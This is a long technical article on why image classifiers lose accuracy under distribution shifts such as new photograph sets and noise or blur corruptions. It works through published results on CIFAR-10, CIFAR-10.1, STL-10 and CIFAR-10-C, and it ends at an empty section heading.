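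Other explanations for the line need fewer assumptions about the data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, trace it to similarity between models. As Miller and colleagues summarise it, their explanation requires that the chance of certain combinations of models making errors changes little under the shift. Mania and Sra also suspect that the good fit on probit axes may be a coincidence. For 66 ImageNet models, two joined straight segments on ordinary axes fit with an R² of 0.997, almost the same as the probit line's. The regularity matters more than the scale, and it appears on both. For CIFAR-10.1, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports an R² of 0.981 on ordinary axes and 0.996 on probit axes.

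### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

The Gaussian model assumes that the data vary equally in every direction. Images don't, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the measurements vary and how they vary together. A linear classifier's probit accuracy is then θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). Independent noise of variance s² in every direction changes Σ to Σ + s²I, which multiplies the variance of the classifier's score by

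1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

This factor depends on θ, so different classifiers suffer different amounts. Those that rely on directions in which clean data hardly vary suffer most.

A simulation by Miller and colleagues shows how differently noise can affect classifiers with the same clean accuracy. Of its 500 coordinates, 490 have a variance of 1/2 and ten have a variance of 1/200, and the noise adds 1/8 to each variance. Suppose one classifier uses only the high-variance coordinates, another uses only the low-variance ones, and both are 95 percent accurate on clean data. Noise raises the standard deviation of the first classifier's score by 12 percent and lowers its accuracy to about 93 percent. It raises the standard deviation of the second's score fivefold and lowers its accuracy to about 63 percent.

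If the noise has the same covariance as the data, up to a constant multiple, the variance of every classifier's score grows by the same factor and the models fall on a line again. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. R² was 0.44 when they added independent Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test set, and 0.93 when they added noise of similar magnitude that had the covariance of CIFAR-10 images. The typical distance from the line fell from about 75 percent of the spread among models to about 26 percent.

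This is good evidence that the match between noise and images matters, though 0.93 is still well below the 0.995 for STL-10. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory can't yet predict which shifts will give a line. The next section discusses what this means for the nature of the noise, such as its fine grain.

An R² of 0.44 shows that the drop in accuracy under noise depends heavily on the model, not that the drop is larger than on STL-10. Some models fall far below the fitted line and others far above it, so failure by the standard of effective robustness is much easier to find under Gaussian noise than on STL-10. For example, the Bayesian networks of Izmailov and colleagues were more accurate than ordinary networks on clean images but less accurate under noise.

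### How far to trust the line

Accuracy on images from a new source does not always follow a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original images. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the new one. One possible reason is that the new test set contains many similar patches from only ten slides. When the team imitated this in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few test images, the linear fit became much worse. STL-10 should be less vulnerable to this problem because it has 11,700 separate photographs.

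It is also easy to raise effective robustness without improving the classifier. If the classifier from the worked example, with accuracies of 95 and 87.5 percent, answered by coin toss a fifth of the time, its accuracies would fall to 86 and 80 percent. The line predicts 77.5 percent on the second set for a classifier with 86 percent on the first, so the damaged classifier would have 2.5 points of effective robustness despite being worse than the original on both sets. For this reason, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies.

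*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, again finds that in-distribution and OOD accuracy are correlated. It attributes the better OOD accuracy of larger models to their higher in-distribution accuracy rather than to their size itself.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that an average can hide the opposite pattern. They searched widely used OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and some of the groups they found make up more than half of the test set. Suppose a weaker model scores 90 percent on one half of a test set and 60 percent on the other, while a stronger model scores 98 and 56 percent. The stronger model is ahead on average, 77 to 75, but behind on half of the images. A search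 for such groups will tend to find some by chance, so it matters that the images in the groups they found share recognisable content.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks show the line because their shifts leave misleading shortcuts intact. A network might recognise ships partly by the sea around them. If ships in the new photographs are also at sea, the shortcut still works, and a network that relies on it more may score higher on both sets. The line would break if the test photographs showed ships in dry docks. STL-10 may well be a benchmark of this kind, since nobody chose its photographs to separate objects from their usual surroundings. A model on the STL-10 line can therefore still depend on cues that would fail elsewhere.

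### Are the new images harder, or only unfamiliar?

CIFAR-10.1 is the best place to study this question, because so little else changes. Recht and colleagues took the 25 most common keywords for each class, and one of them picked about 9,000 candidate images from Tiny Images. Another removed the unclear ones. They then sampled from the rest to match CIFAR-10's mixture of keywords, and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. Here are five of the 30 models they tested, with accuracies in percent:

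| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 times |
| ResNeXt-29 (4x64d) | 96.4 | 89.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 times |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 times |
| VGG-16 | 93.6 | 85.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 times |
| AlexNet | 82.0 | 68.9 | 13 | 1.7 times |

Standard ResNets lose 8 to 9 points. Years of competition on the CIFAR-10 test set might have produced models that suit only that set, but the ranking barely changes and the best models extend their lead on the new images. Recht and colleagues checked several other explanations:

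- Chance accounts for little, since the drops are well beyond the margin of error.
- About 800 of the CIFAR-10 test images are near-copies of training images, which explains at most 1 point.
- Retuning VGG-16's training settings raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.25 to 85.84 percent.
- Adding 1,010 of the new images to the training set gave 85.06 and 85.36 percent in two trials, compared with 84.9 without them.

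Recht and colleagues take the small gain from the added images as evidence that there is no large shift between the two sets. This evidence is weak, because the 1,010 added images are only 2 percent of the enlarged training set and might have had little effect even if the shift were large.

Their own suggestion is that the new set has a different mix of easy and hard images. Suppose a model's error rate is e on easy images and κe on hard ones. If a share h of the images is hard, its overall error rate is

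e × (1 − h + κh).

If models misclassify hard images ten times as often as easy ones, the share of hard images would have to rise from 5 to 26 percent to produce VGG-16's 2.3-fold increase in errors. The resulting accuracies fall on a straight line, but every model's errors should also grow by the same factor, because e cancels when we divide one error rate by the other. In the table the factor ranges from 1.7 to 2.9, so this simple version of the mixture does not fit the data of Recht and colleagues, who offer the mixture only as an illustration.

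A later version by the same team places images on a continuous scale of hardness and gives each model a skill level. As Miller and colleagues explain, this produces a straight line on probit axes and fits better, but it leaves open what "hardness" is. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) tries to measure hardness with a confusion score computed from models' predictions. It finds more high-confusion images in OOD test sets and identifies them as a major source of the accuracy drop. But an image can confuse models because it is unclear or because their training images were different, and a score based on their predictions does not separate these two causes.

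Classifiers that never trained on CIFAR-10 can help separate the effect of bias towards CIFAR-10 from that of harder images. Miller and colleagues took networks trained only on ImageNet, gave them resized images from CIFAR-10 and its reproductions, and counted only the ImageNet categories that correspond to CIFAR-10 classes. These networks should score the same on the original test set and the reproductions if the reproductions are no harder, and should lose as much accuracy as networks trained on CIFAR-10 if difficulty explains the whole drop. They lost some accuracy, but less than the networks trained on CIFAR-10, so both bias and harder images contribute to the drop.

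People, by contrast, do about equally well on the original and reproduced sets, according to earlier studies that Miller and colleagues cite. Recht and colleagues also looked through the images that most models got wrong and found all of them recognisable. The extra difficulty therefore affects current models rather than people, so the loss on CIFAR-10.1 is a failure by the standard of human performance.

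### Comparison with a model trained on STL-10

ImageNet networks can't serve as a neutral reference for STL-10, because STL-10's images come from ImageNet. A model trained on STL-10 is the natural alternative. Cicek and Soatto (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Regularized Conditional Alignment*, trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and tested each on both datasets. They used the nine shared classes and shrank STL-10 images to 32 by 32 pixels by local averaging.

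| Training set | Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 92.04 | 79.41 |
| STL-10 | 4,500 | 65.44 | 77.02 |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 beats the one trained on STL-10 by 2.4 points on STL-10's own test images. But the STL-10 network is a weak baseline for judging whether the CIFAR-10 network fails. Cicek and Soatto attribute the STL-10 network's low score to a shortage of training images, since it had only a tenth as many as the CIFAR-10 network. The comparison shows that ten times as much data from a different source can be more useful than a small amount from the right source, but it doesn't show that 79 percent is close to the best possible accuracy.

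The other two accuracies say more about the cause of the loss. If STL-10 images were simply harder, a network trained on STL-10 should do better on CIFAR-10 than at home. It does 11.6 points worse. The CIFAR-10 network loses 12.6 points in the other direction, so each network does much better on the source it knows. Suppose that unfamiliarity costs both networks the same number of points, u, and that STL-10 is harder by v points. Then

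u + v = 12.6 and u − v = 11.6,

which gives u = 12.1 and v = 0.5. This is a crude calculation, because the networks differ greatly in accuracy and in the amount of training data, and unfamiliarity need not cost them the same. On the probit scale, difficulty accounts for about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 network's loss instead of a twenty-fifth. Either way, unfamiliarity is much the larger part.

A better comparison would be a network trained on 45,000 photographs from STL-10's source, which would probably score well above 79 percent. By that standard, the loss on STL-10 would be a failure to learn what the two sources have in common, even though nearly every ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails in the same way.

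For corruptions, the equivalent reference is a network trained on corrupted images, or people shown the same images. A person can presumably still recognise a horse through light fog or mild noise, so most of the accuracy lost to a mild corruption is a failure of the network. At the highest severities, part of the loss may be unavoidable, because people may not recognise the object either.

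## Why can noise or blur hurt more than a change of dataset?

Noise and blur alter the fine detail of a picture, which CIFAR-10 networks use heavily but people mostly don't need. New photographs probably contain much the same kind of detail as the training images, which would explain why many corruptions lower accuracy more than STL-10 does. Accuracy on STL-10 still falls by 11 points or more, and this difference in detail doesn't explain that drop.

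### Low and high spatial frequencies

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, the widest vertical stripes do this once, and the narrowest do it 16 times, alternating from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies carry large patches, such as a dark ship on pale water, while high frequencies carry fur, grain and the sharpness of edges.

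The power of a wave is the square of its strength. In natural photographs, average power falls steeply as frequency rises. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) gives the usual formula:

S(f) = A f^(−α), with α close to 2,

so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also measured a slope near −2 on a set of photographs. The spectrum of CIFAR-10 has the same general shape, as Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, show.

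White noise changes each pixel independently and has the same average power at every frequency. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are all close to white. *The Shape of Events* (2026) points out that they have energy at low frequencies too, although they look like fine grain. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which leaves low frequencies almost intact and removes high ones.

### How noise can hide detail but not the object

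Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with a standard deviation of 0.25. Besides its overall brightness, the picture has 1,023 frequency components. Suppose their power follows 1/f². The sum of 1/f² over all the components is about 20.7, so a component at frequency f has power

0.25² / (20.7 f²) ≈ 0.0030 / f².

Now add white noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It puts 0.2² / 1,024, or about 0.000039, into every component. The picture's power divided by the noise's power is then about 77 / f²:

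| Cycles across the picture | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture's power relative to the noise | 77 | 19 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The 48 components at four cycles or fewer hold 54 percent of the picture's variance but less than 5 percent of the noise's. There the picture is about 18 times as powerful as the noise, so a person can still make out the large shapes. Above 12 cycles, the noise is about three times as powerful as the picture, so a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the texture of their fur would struggle even when a person could still see an animal.

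Halving the noise quadruples every ratio in the table, and the noise is then barely as strong as the picture even at 16 cycles. If the frequency account is right, the strength of the noise should therefore matter a great deal.

### Do networks depend on the detail that noise and blur damage?

High frequencies contain enough information to classify many images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet models trained and tested on images with the low frequencies removed reached over 50 percent accuracy, using patterns that are almost invisible to people. A network that uses such patterns does well as long as the test images contain them too.

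Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies matter to a CIFAR-10 classifier by adding one wave at a time to the test images. Every wave had the same total strength, corresponding to a typical change of about 0.125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28x10 was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies.

They then changed what the network could learn from. They trained one version on images with added Gaussian noise, which makes fine detail less reliable. Another version had a low-pass filter before its first layer to remove high frequencies from the image. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severities of each corruption.

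| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 96.26 | 93.69 | 92.35 |
| brightness | 94.93 | 92.44 | 89.96 |
| fog | 89.97 | 71.94 | 81.91 |
| contrast | 82.25 | 57.03 | 69.17 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73 | 79.07 | 89.29 |
| frosted-glass blur | 56.77 | 80.46 | 87.70 |
| shot noise | 67.73 | 92.33 | 74.47 |
| impulse noise | 54.28 | 83.08 | 59.99 |

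The filter lowers accuracy on clean images by about 4 points but raises it under frosted-glass blur by 31. This is strong evidence that much of the damage from blur comes from the network's use of fine detail. Both changes also lower accuracy under fog and contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies. A network that can't use fine detail has less information left to use when the large patches fade.

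The filter helps much less with noise. It keeps a square of 15 by 15 frequencies, or 225 out of 1,024, so it blocks about 78 percent of white noise's power. Yet it recovers only about 7 of the 28.5 points that the ordinary network loses under shot noise. The noise that remains at low and middle frequencies must still do considerable harm, which is consistent with the results of the single-wave test.

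Unlike the earlier figures, these results can be compared with those on STL-10. The ordinary network averages 77.28 percent accuracy over fifteen corruptions (with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost), a drop of 19 points. Maddox and colleagues' network of the same design, with almost the same clean accuracy, lost 11.1 points on the shared STL-10 classes, or 14.5 if 30 percent of the monkeys counted as correct. Either way, this design loses more accuracy on the average corruption than on STL-10.

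The drop in accuracy varies widely around the average. Brightness lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points, fog by 6.3 and elastic stretching by 10.3, all less than the drop on STL-10. Snow and defocus blur lower it by 11.2 and 11.7, about the same as the lower estimate for STL-10. Nine of the fifteen corruptions lower it by more than 15 points, and impulse noise lowers it by 42.

### Where the frequency account falls short

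Frequencies do not fully explain a network's robustness, since training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make the network less accurate on foggy images. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, matching its average strength at each frequency to that of the fog corruption. This lowered accuracy from 74.29 to 46.26 percent under the strongest fog, and from 96.06 to 90.90 percent under the mildest.

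A power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, note that this alignment carries most of an image's structure, such as its edges. Random noise can therefore match fog's spectrum without looking like fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that the failure also occurs because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones.

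Later experiments support the basic idea but give less reason to think that avoiding high frequencies makes a network robust in general. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. The network did better on pixelated images but 1.91 percent worse under noise, and its overall gain on corrupted images was only 0.27 percent. *FastDINOv2* (2025) found the reverse tradeoff in a different kind of model, where training that encouraged the use of high frequencies made the model more robust to low-frequency corruptions but more sensitive to high-frequency ones.

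A network does not necessarily become more robust by using less fine detail. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), which compared 48 ImageNet models with the same ResNet-50 design but different training. Across the whole group, a model's ability to classify images from their low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with robustness. The ability to classify from high frequencies correlated positively with robustness, though the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point. The robustness score averages several benchmarks, including one made of difficult unaltered photographs, so opposite effects on noise and fog could cancel out.

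How much a shift hurts a network depends on whether it disturbs the frequencies the network uses. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on tasks such as classifying textiles and tissue samples. Those networks depended heavily on a few low frequencies. The mildest level of fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70 percent, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. The same level of fog barely affected a CIFAR-10 network, which used a more balanced range of frequencies.

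### When a linear model benefits from blur

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical account of why blur and noise might have opposite effects. Its model is linear and has more inputs than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the set with the smallest weights.

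The analysis uses the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels ranked by how much they vary. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, these directions are approximately the waves described above, and the eigenvalues are their powers. In CIFAR-10, the jth eigenvalue is roughly proportional to j^(−1.29) over the first 100 directions, according to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), so the hundredth direction has about 1/380 of the variance of the first.

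An interpolator fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Under suitable conditions, it can fit the wrong labels using many directions along which the data barely vary. This does little harm on ordinary test images, which also barely vary along those directions. But if a shift adds variance there, the wrong labels it fitted start to affect its predictions.

Suppose there are n training examples and k strong directions, and let R be the effective number of weak directions. A shift multiplies the eigenvalues of the strong directions by α and those of the weak ones by β. Up to constant factors, the error that comes from fitting wrong labels is

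- k/n + n/R on the original distribution
- α(k/n) + β(n/R) on the shifted distribution.

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if it lowers the error and malignant if it raises it. If k/n = 0.05 and n/R = 0.20, the original error is 0.25. A blur with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2 lowers it to 0.085. Noise that leaves the strong directions unchanged but triples the weak ones (α = 1, β = 3) raises it to 0.65.

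A shift that weakens the strong directions and strengthens the weak ones can raise or lower the error. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the error in this example rises from 0.25 to 0.425. If there were many more weak directions, so that n/R was only 0.01, the same shift would lower the error from 0.06 to 0.045. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model and the amount of training data as well as the spectrum of the shifted data.

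Mallinar and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10's dog and truck images, using 500 to 2,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The linear model was more accurate on images with CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian blur than on clean images, and less accurate on images with its Gaussian noise. With 2,000 training images and severity 3, the excess error was about 0.30 under blur and 0.47 under noise. With 500 training images, it was 0.25 under blur and 0.31 under noise. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

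The benefit of blur did not extend to ResNet-18. When Mallinar and colleagues trained that network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, both corruptions hurt, though blur hurt less than noise. The training was also unusual, because they randomly changed between 10 and 90 percent of the labels and had the network fit them. They attribute the difference to the data having far more training images than numbers in each image, so that the theory's main condition does not hold even though ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters.

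We can also expect blur to hurt a good classifier because it can remove detail the classifier relies on. The theory's basic case assumes that one linear rule gives the correct answer for both original and shifted inputs, so the correct answer for a blurred input depends only on what is left after blurring. This assumption can fail in CIFAR-10-C, where a blurred cat keeps the label "cat" even if the blur has removed the detail that distinguished it from a dog. A crude linear model may never have used that detail, but a network with 96 percent accuracy probably did.

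### What the training images have covered

Frequency is one way to describe how a corrupted image differs from the training images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) use a broader one, based on a network's features, to study why data augmentation protects against some corruptions that it never includes.

Their first experiment tested several CIFAR-10 networks on motion blur. They trained each network with one type of alteration, overlaying several altered copies of each image. Networks trained with shifted, sheared or rotated copies did much better under motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. None of them had trained on motion blur itself, but overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like it.

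To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues applied an alteration to a sample of images and averaged the change it made to the features of a separately trained network. If f(t) is that average change for an alteration t, the distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

the minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where the average is over random versions c of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the sampled augmentations comes close to the corruption. They calculated it for 512 combinations of nine basic alterations and trained a network with each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because brightness already varies a lot from image to image.

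The minimum is a better choice than the average because even a few similar training examples help a network a lot. In another test, networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise had low error on impulse noise alone until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

If a network is robust because its training augmentations resemble the test corruptions, it should be less robust to corruptions that do not resemble the augmentations. Mintun and colleagues built ten new corruptions that are very different from those in CIFAR-10-C but equally hard for a network with standard training. The table gives error rates in percent.

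| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lowers the error by 10 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 3.3 on the dissimilar corruptions. AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration, lowers it by 16 points on CIFAR-10-C and by about 11 on the dissimilar corruptions. Augmentation therefore helps most against corruptions that resemble it, but a varied mixture also gives some protection against others.

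The same reasoning may apply to ordinary training images. A collection of 50,000 photographs from the web probably includes some that are dim, hazy or slightly out of focus, and the result with impulse noise suggests that a small share could be enough. Few photographs contain randomly coloured pixels. This difference would explain why the ordinary network of Yin and colleagues loses 1.3 points to brightness and 42 to impulse noise. None of these studies counted such photographs in CIFAR-10, so this is a guess.

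### Do new photographs stay within familiar statistics?

These findings suggest the hypothesis that new photographs mostly stay within the range of low-level image statistics seen in training, such as brightness, contrast, texture and the balance of frequencies, while strong corruptions fall outside it. The claim about new photographs has some indirect support. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes work showing that very different sets of real images, including CIFAR-10, have eigenvalues that follow a power law, unlike uncorrelated random data.

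The mild corruptions fit the hypothesis well. Fog lowers the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network by only 0.2 points at the lightest severity, 5.5 points at severity 4 and 22 points at severity 5. Fog mainly affects low frequencies at every severity, so the jump at severity 5 counts against the idea that only high-frequency corruptions do serious harm. Such a jump would be expected if light fog resembles some training photographs and very thick fog resembles none. Miller and colleagues' noise experiment also fits the hypothesis, since accuracy became more predictable when the noise had the covariance of CIFAR-10 images.

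Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the spectra of the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 differ from those of CIFAR-10 at low frequencies, as they do under the brightness and contrast corruptions. Gaussian and impulse noise are high-frequency shifts. This supports the view that the new photographs leave fine detail mostly unchanged. But Recht and colleagues' WideResNet-28x10 lost 6.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, nearly five times what Yin and colleagues' network of the same design lost to brightness, so something other than the spectrum must account for most of that loss.

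The spectral comparison is also less direct for new photographs than for corruptions. For a corruption, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its altered copy and measured the power of the difference. CIFAR-10.1 has no matching pairs, so they subtracted the average spectrum of each class in one dataset from that in the other. This method would show no difference between two sets of horse photographs with the same average spectrum, even if one set showed whole animals and the other only heads.

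The loss of 11 to 13 points on STL-10 is therefore evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that familiar statistics guarantee good accuracy. A photograph can have ordinary brightness, texture and sharpness and still show an unfamiliar kind of airplane from an unfamiliar angle. Backgrounds can matter too. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on photographs with four types of background, such as water or grass, and tested them on a fifth. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 8 percent, which suggests that the networks had learned to use the backgrounds. A weaker version of the hypothesis is still consistent with these results. In this version, unfamiliar statistics are one source of error, which strong noise and blur add to any others the network already has.

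Even the weaker version lacks a direct test on STL-10. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10.1 but not of STL-10, and Mintun and colleagues measured distances only between alterations. The answer may also depend on how researchers shrink STL-10's photographs, since some methods smooth away more detail than others. Researchers could check this by shrinking the same photographs in several ways, measuring how far each version's spectrum is from CIFAR-10's, and testing one classifier on all of them. If accuracy hardly changed, the loss on STL-10 would have to come mainly from what the photographs show.

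## What changes inside the network under each shift?

Strong corruptions scatter the features of images from the same class and weaken the signal that reaches a network's last layers. New photographs seem to shift the average features much less, though they still leave the classes less distinct than on the original test images. As corruptions get stronger, the drop in a network's accuracy correlates closely with the damage to its class structure, but internal change and accuracy loss don't always occur together. None of the available measurements were made on STL-10.

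### How corruption breaks up the classes

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) checks whether a vision transformer gives images of the same class similar features. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Athreya and Rosen took one that had been trained on a large ImageNet collection, trained it further on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and recorded its features for 200 test images, 20 from each class.

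They measure the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which ignores how long the vectors are. The images then form clusters:

1. Every image starts as a cluster of its own.
2. Any two images closer than a chosen threshold join the same cluster, as do images linked by a chain of such pairs.
3. As the threshold rises, clusters merge until all the images form one.

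Two scores describe the clusters at a given threshold. Global purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Per-class purity is the share of a class's images in that class's largest cluster, averaged over the classes. If 12 of the 20 dog images form one cluster and the other eight are each on their own, the dogs' per-class purity is 0.6, but global purity can still be 1 because none of these clusters mixes classes.

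On clean images, per-class purity stays near 0.05, the lowest value possible with 20 images per class, through the early and middle layers. It reaches 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last, so this network separates the classes only near the end. The table shows how four CIFAR-10-C corruptions affect the last layer, with results averaged over three samples of images.

| Test images | Severity | Per-class purity | Global purity | Clusters | Accuracy |
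|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | – | 0.87 | 0.96 | 33 | 95.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 58 | 88.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 83 | 75.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 128 | 68.3 |
| motion blur | 3 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 76 | 85.7 |
| motion blur | 5 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 94 | 81.8 |
| fog | 3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 34 | 92.2 |
| fog | 5 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 94 | 75.8 |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 77 | 85.2 |
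| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 89 | 80.0 |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of clusters rises from 33 to 128 and per-class purity falls from 0.87 to 0.37, while global purity hardly changes. Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes split into more clusters instead of mixing with each other.

Most of the 128 clusters must contain only one image. A per-class purity of 0.37 means that a class's largest cluster holds about 7 of its 20 images. If each class has its own main cluster, the ten main clusters hold about 74 images, which leaves 126 for the other 118 clusters. The noise therefore splits each class into one small cluster and many isolated images.

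This makes the high global purity less informative than it looks, because a cluster of one image always counts as pure. The choice of threshold may also matter. HOLE selects its intermediate thresholds with a score that weights global purity at 0.7 and per-class purity at 0.3, so it tends to skip thresholds at which the classes have merged.

In another experiment in the same paper, Athreya and Rosen did find merging when they turned 10 percent of the pixels black or white. This lowered the transformer's accuracy from 96 to 62 percent, and most of the classes joined a single cluster at a much lower threshold than on clean images.

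Shattering and merging could both result from the network no longer placing images closer to their own class than to other classes. Suppose that, on clean images, each image is about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour in the same class and 0.5 from the nearest image of another class. Any threshold between those values recovers the classes. If noise makes both distances 0.3, no threshold does, because a lower one leaves every image on its own and a higher one joins everything.

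The damage also depends on the network. Athreya and Rosen repeated the test with ResNet-50, which was 89.5 percent accurate on clean images. Mild Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy to 63 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the transformer. Black and white pixels reduced it to 10 percent, no better than guessing, and ResNet-50's clusters almost completely collapsed.

### Weaker signals and predictions that drift

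Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vectors, but length changes too. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, feature vectors tend to get shorter in the later layers and the network's predictions drift towards a constant.

That constant is usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the image. If L is the loss that training minimises and y₁ to y_N are the training labels, it is the f that minimises

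(1/N) × the sum of L(f, yᵢ) over all N labels.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with the usual loss, this means giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10 percent.

To find out why this happens, Kang and colleagues measured the layers of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 as they made its test images noisier. Each layer multiplies its input features h by a weight matrix W, adds fixed numbers b (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Their explanation has four steps:

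1. The features of training images lie mostly along the few directions to which W responds strongly.
2. Noise moves part of the features out of those directions, so Wh gets shorter.
3. The signal from the image gets weaker still as it passes through more layers.
4. The biases, which are the same for every image, increasingly determine the output, and on their own they produce a prediction close to the constant.

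An extreme case shows how a layer can lose the signal. Suppose W responds to only one direction, v, so that

Wh = s(v·h)u,

where u and v have length 1 and s is a fixed number. A feature vector of length 1 that points along v produces an output of length s. If noise turns it by 60 degrees without changing its length, the output is only half as long.

Kang and colleagues prove a related result for deep two-class networks without biases, trained in infinitely small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each weight matrix responds almost entirely to a single direction. If the features at any layer have almost no component along that layer's direction, the final output is small. Real CIFAR-10 networks differ from this setting in several ways, so the measurements on ResNet20 are more direct evidence.

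Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so smaller outputs alone cannot explain the drift. This rise is expected if predictions move towards the best constant rather than simply towards zero.

However, shorter features don't necessarily lower accuracy. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0, so that the softmax function gives the first class a probability of 87 percent. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 lowers that probability to 67 percent, but the first class still wins. The prediction changes only if the features change direction or become so short that unequal biases decide the outcome. The shrinking therefore explains a loss of confidence more directly than a loss of accuracy.

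What the constant is depends on how the network trained. In one test, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without seeing the image, the expected reward for naming any particular class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so the best constant policy is to decline. As the team added noise to pictures of automobiles, the network's predicted rewards moved towards these values and it declined more often. An ordinary classifier has no such option, so it goes on naming a class even when the image contributes little to its output.

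The drift also occurs under shifts other than corruptions. Kang and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and on several sets of unaltered photographs. It grew with the size of the shift, which they measured by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new data from the training data. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, were an exception.

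### What new photographs change

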